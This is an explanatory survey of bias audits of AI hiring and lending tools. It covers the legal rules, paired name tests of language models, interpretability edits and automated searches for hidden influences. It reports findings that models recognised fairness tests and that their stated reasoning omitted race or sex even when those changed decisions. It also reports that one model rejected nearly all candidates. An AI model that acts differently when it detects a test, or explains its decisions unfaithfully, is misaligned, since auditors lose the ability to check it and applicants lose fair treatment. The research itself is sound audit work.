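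Lenders and auditors also need to know which groups applicants belong to. Chockler and Halpern would require banks to ask for every sensitive variable, but US credit rules restrict what lenders may ask, except when they are testing their own compliance. Lenders therefore often estimate race from other information. Some asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep using these estimates to check their compliance, but it declined to add this to the rule.

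### Hiring audits in New York and bias testing in Europe

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer using a covered hiring tool must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The city's rules base the audit on impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selected 64% of one group and 46% of another, the second group's ratio would be 0.72. The rules cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but set no minimum ratio. They also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, for which the statistical evidence is already weakest.

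An impact ratio is evidence about disparate impact, but it does not show which inputs caused any gap between groups. A tool that used race directly could have a ratio of 1 if another input cancelled the effect.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most AI systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and requires their developers to look for bias. Article 10(5) lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These safeguards could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the developer's tests on the same data.

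The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit systems until December 2, 2027, at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing so that it covers other AI systems.

### Whether auditors should get more than query access

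The best argument for wider access is that an auditor cannot use queries to answer several legal questions, including what the lender intended, whether postcode predicts repayment, and whether a fairer model would have been equally accurate. Without knowing how the lender computes its inputs, the auditor might also miss a sensitive variable used to compute an allowed one.

Developers object that wider access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Ajarra and Basu warn that even queries can let an auditor reconstruct a model, and they design their method to reveal less. They prove that choosing a limited set of the method's queries that would identify the model is NP-complete. In their experiments, many different models remained consistent with an accurate audit. But a regulator investigating a new suspicion may need queries that such a method restricts.

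Full access to the weights would not resolve most of these disputes. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggested that it adds little to estimates of the gap between groups, and the weights contain no record of a bank's intentions. A regulator would usually learn more from the input rules, actual decisions, repayment records and design documents. Access to the model's internals is easier to justify when those records conflict with the bank's answers to queries. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets authorities demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

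## Paired tests of language models that screen people

An auditor with only query access can test how a language model responds to signs of race or sex by submitting the same job application twice under different names and comparing the answers. Employers also have reason to care about these paired tests. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face a class action alleging that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

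### From employers to language models

The design comes from field experiments on hiring. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A 2022 experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a callback gap of about two percentage points.

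A language model can judge two CVs that differ only in the name in separate sessions, whereas an employer who received both would become suspicious. Gao and colleagues created 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings, changing only the name within each pair, and asked a model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave both applications the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. Its acceptance rate was therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, higher for White names, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. With only 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2.1 points, as large as the gap.

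A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but the gap was only 3.0 points in favour of Black names because about 1,460 of those pairs favoured the other name. Some of the changes may be random, since models can answer an identical request differently even when their settings are meant to prevent it. Auditors should therefore resubmit some unchanged applications to measure this noise.

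Paired tests also need to compare the noise with the right quantity. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) originally compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. But the spread of six random scores, from lowest to highest, is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so noise alone would produce almost all of that ratio.

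### What the difference measures

Let f(x, s) be the model's answer to application x with signal s, such as a name. A paired test estimates the average of

f(x, s₁) − f(x, s₀)

over the applications tested. Nothing else in the application changes, so no confounder can explain the difference. The result is the effect of that signal on that model, with that prompt and for that set of applications. It is not the effect of race, even if one accepts that race can have an effect, because a name is only one sign of race and may suggest other things.

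The effect of race measured by a paired test is also different from the disparity in ratings among real applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, measured both using applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in Texas. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants, but White applicants were more likely to score at least 4. Because the applicants had different qualifications, these gaps do not measure how the model responded to race.

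The researchers then made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Eight models from that period generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones.

Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the gaps between groups. The remaining text still predicted race and sex fairly accurately. A hiring tool that deletes names before scoring would therefore pass every name test but could still penalize a group through other details, as the lender does through postcode.

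### Studies that disagree about who benefits

Another early study, by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), tested three models that match CVs to jobs. The models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured the opposite groups. Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, whereas ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think this reversal between generations probably came from changes in how developers train models to behave. But they tested only one model from before 2024, and they did not test the effect of training.

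Keita and colleagues wrote male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. However, the versions also differed in their use of stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

In a smaller test with 300 CVs, both versions had the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. The original gap therefore came partly from the descriptions.

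Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear differences in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests, mostly about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, but were 0.2 percentage points less likely to make the shortlist.

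### Names, rankings and other choices by the auditor

These studies used different models and required different outputs from them, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it.

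The rankings also depended on the order in which candidates were listed. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings. An auditor who always listed the White name first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

Models can also recognise a side-by-side comparison as a test. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they tied all applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood too, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank applications of different quality and rotated the names among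 them. The models then identified only 2% of the requests as bias tests.

In a follow-up test, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the researchers then noticed that they had accidentally put those names on weaker applications. When they compared ratings for the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

The result of a paired test can also depend on how race is signalled. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling race by name, dialect, past conversations or an explicit label. On some tasks, some models appeared to favour Black users when race was signalled one way and to disfavour them when it was signalled another way.

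Three different lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99. But the changes for Black and White names were just as closely correlated with each other, so much of the change may have come from including a name at all. Two lists could therefore produce closely correlated changes but different racial gaps.

### When realistic prompts bring out a gap

Simple prompts can make a model look fairer than it is in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a test from earlier research. A model read a real CV from an IT worker, with a name that signalled race and sex, and decided whether to offer an interview. The prompt also told the model not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results across four versions of this instruction. Four models with publicly downloadable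 weights showed racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points.

The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

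Asking these three models to reason first removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this test, so the researchers replaced it with an older version. Every clear gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, a possible cause of the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained. They also found gaps when they used details about General Motors and Palantir, so the effect was not specific to Meta.

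The models' written reasoning did not reveal that race or sex affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned neither attribute for any of the 63 CVs on which changing the candidate's race or sex changed its decision. GPT-3.5's explanations had likewise left out gender when it compared candidates for a nursing job.

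### Editing activations to close the gap

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the influence of race and sex inside the four open-weight models. They ran each model on artificial examples and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages for White and Black people, after scaling, gave a direction associated with race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

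Suppose activations for White names average 3 along the race direction and those for Black names average 1. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint of 2 along that direction and leaves everything else unchanged. For a single direction, this is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original set of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint. The researchers made this change in every layer and for every word or word fragment the model read.

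The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gap when the CV gave no name but mentioned an alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges may also differ in prestige, but the edit was based on race, so its effect suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

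To measure the cost, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Score before editing | Score after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit changed the share of candidates each model accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points in settings without a gap. But a model could accept the same share while choosing worse candidates, and neither this check nor MMLU would detect that. An employer that can only query a model could not make the edit.

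Karvonen and Marks did not include detailed job descriptions, and the models they tested are no longer current. Vohra and Ravikiran obtained null results from newer models, but their prompts were short and contained no company details, so these results do not show that the problem has gone away.

### Searching for influences that models do not mention

An auditor who tests only names could miss influences that nobody thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search using query access alone:

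1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes a feature and one that removes it. Another check discards features whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. The audited model judges both versions and explains its decisions. The search starts with a small sample and adds more applications for features that still look promising.
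4. The search reports a feature if it significantly shifts decisions in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs whose decisions differ.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, citing the applicant's debts. It approved the same application after a sentence about religion was changed, describing the debts as manageable. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion.

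The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every unmentioned effect of sex they found favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In hiring, these effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. The search also found influences that earlier audits of the same hiring data had not tested. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who knew Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applicants with better English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4. A lender might defend a preference for good English, but English ability could also act as a proxy for national origin.

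To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalize certain features. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. But the search can't find an influence that the first language model never suggests, and its edits may still change more than one feature.

The method also drops influences that a model mentions in its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the search reported fewer hidden influences for Grok. Mentioning an influence doesn't make it lawful, so an auditor looking for discrimination should keep those results too.

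Developers could use similar comparisons to improve models' explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a single factor to a prompt and, if the decision changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that factor.

### What else a name suggests

A model that responds to a name may be responding to something other than race. A first name can suggest when or where someone was born, and Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names may also signal income, education and citizenship. Morla and colleagues found that, for the names in their own audit, perceived social class closely followed perceived race. They conclude that any disparity they measure is a response to everything the name conveys.

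A name's rarity could also affect the result of a test, because language models split rare words into several pieces. In the list of 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), the split names were concentrated among the Asian, Black and Hispanic ones. A system that handled split names badly could therefore appear to discriminate by race.

These objections limit what the auditor can say about the cause, but an applicant whose name lowers her score loses the same opportunity whether the model associates the name with race or with poverty. The distinction matters more in a legal dispute about whether the model treated her differently because of race.

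Researchers can reduce the problem by using many names for each group, so that the associations of any one name have less effect. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and sex. But more names won't help if most names in one group suggest a lower social class. In that case, researchers can match the groups using existing ratings of the income and education that people associate with each name. They can also state the applicant's age and education in both versions, so that the model has less to infer from the name. Repeating the test with other signals, such as membership of a professional association, shows whether the result depends on names, though those signals have associations of their own.

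### What an auditor can say after finding no difference

A test may find no statistically significant difference only because it was too small. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to assess patients who differed only in stated or implied race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The tests showed that differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. But in the first of their two studies, the results for prescribing strong painkillers were too imprecise to rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

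An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Vohra and Ravikiran used differences reported in the earlier study of charitable aid as their limits. In the hiring rankings, they ruled out a penalty of 0.067 places against Black names, but their lending and medical tests were not sensitive enough to do the same. Limits taken from an earlier result do not establish how much disparity an employer or regulator should tolerate.

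Planting a known disparity in the data also helps to show whether the analysis can detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted an effect of 0.50 in their medical rankings and recovered 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish a planted effect of 0.10 from zero.

Their result for shortlisting is precise enough to be useful. With their prompt, names and applications, replacing a White name with a Black one changed the shortlisting rate by between −0.5 and +0.2 percentage points, averaged over five models. An auditor of one employer's tool would need a separate interval for that tool's model. Even that interval could not show that the model does not depend on race, because the model might respond to other signals of race, such as a college or a dialect, or its responses to names might cancel out across applicants. The auditor would also have to run the pairs again if the employer later added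 a description of its culture to the prompt.
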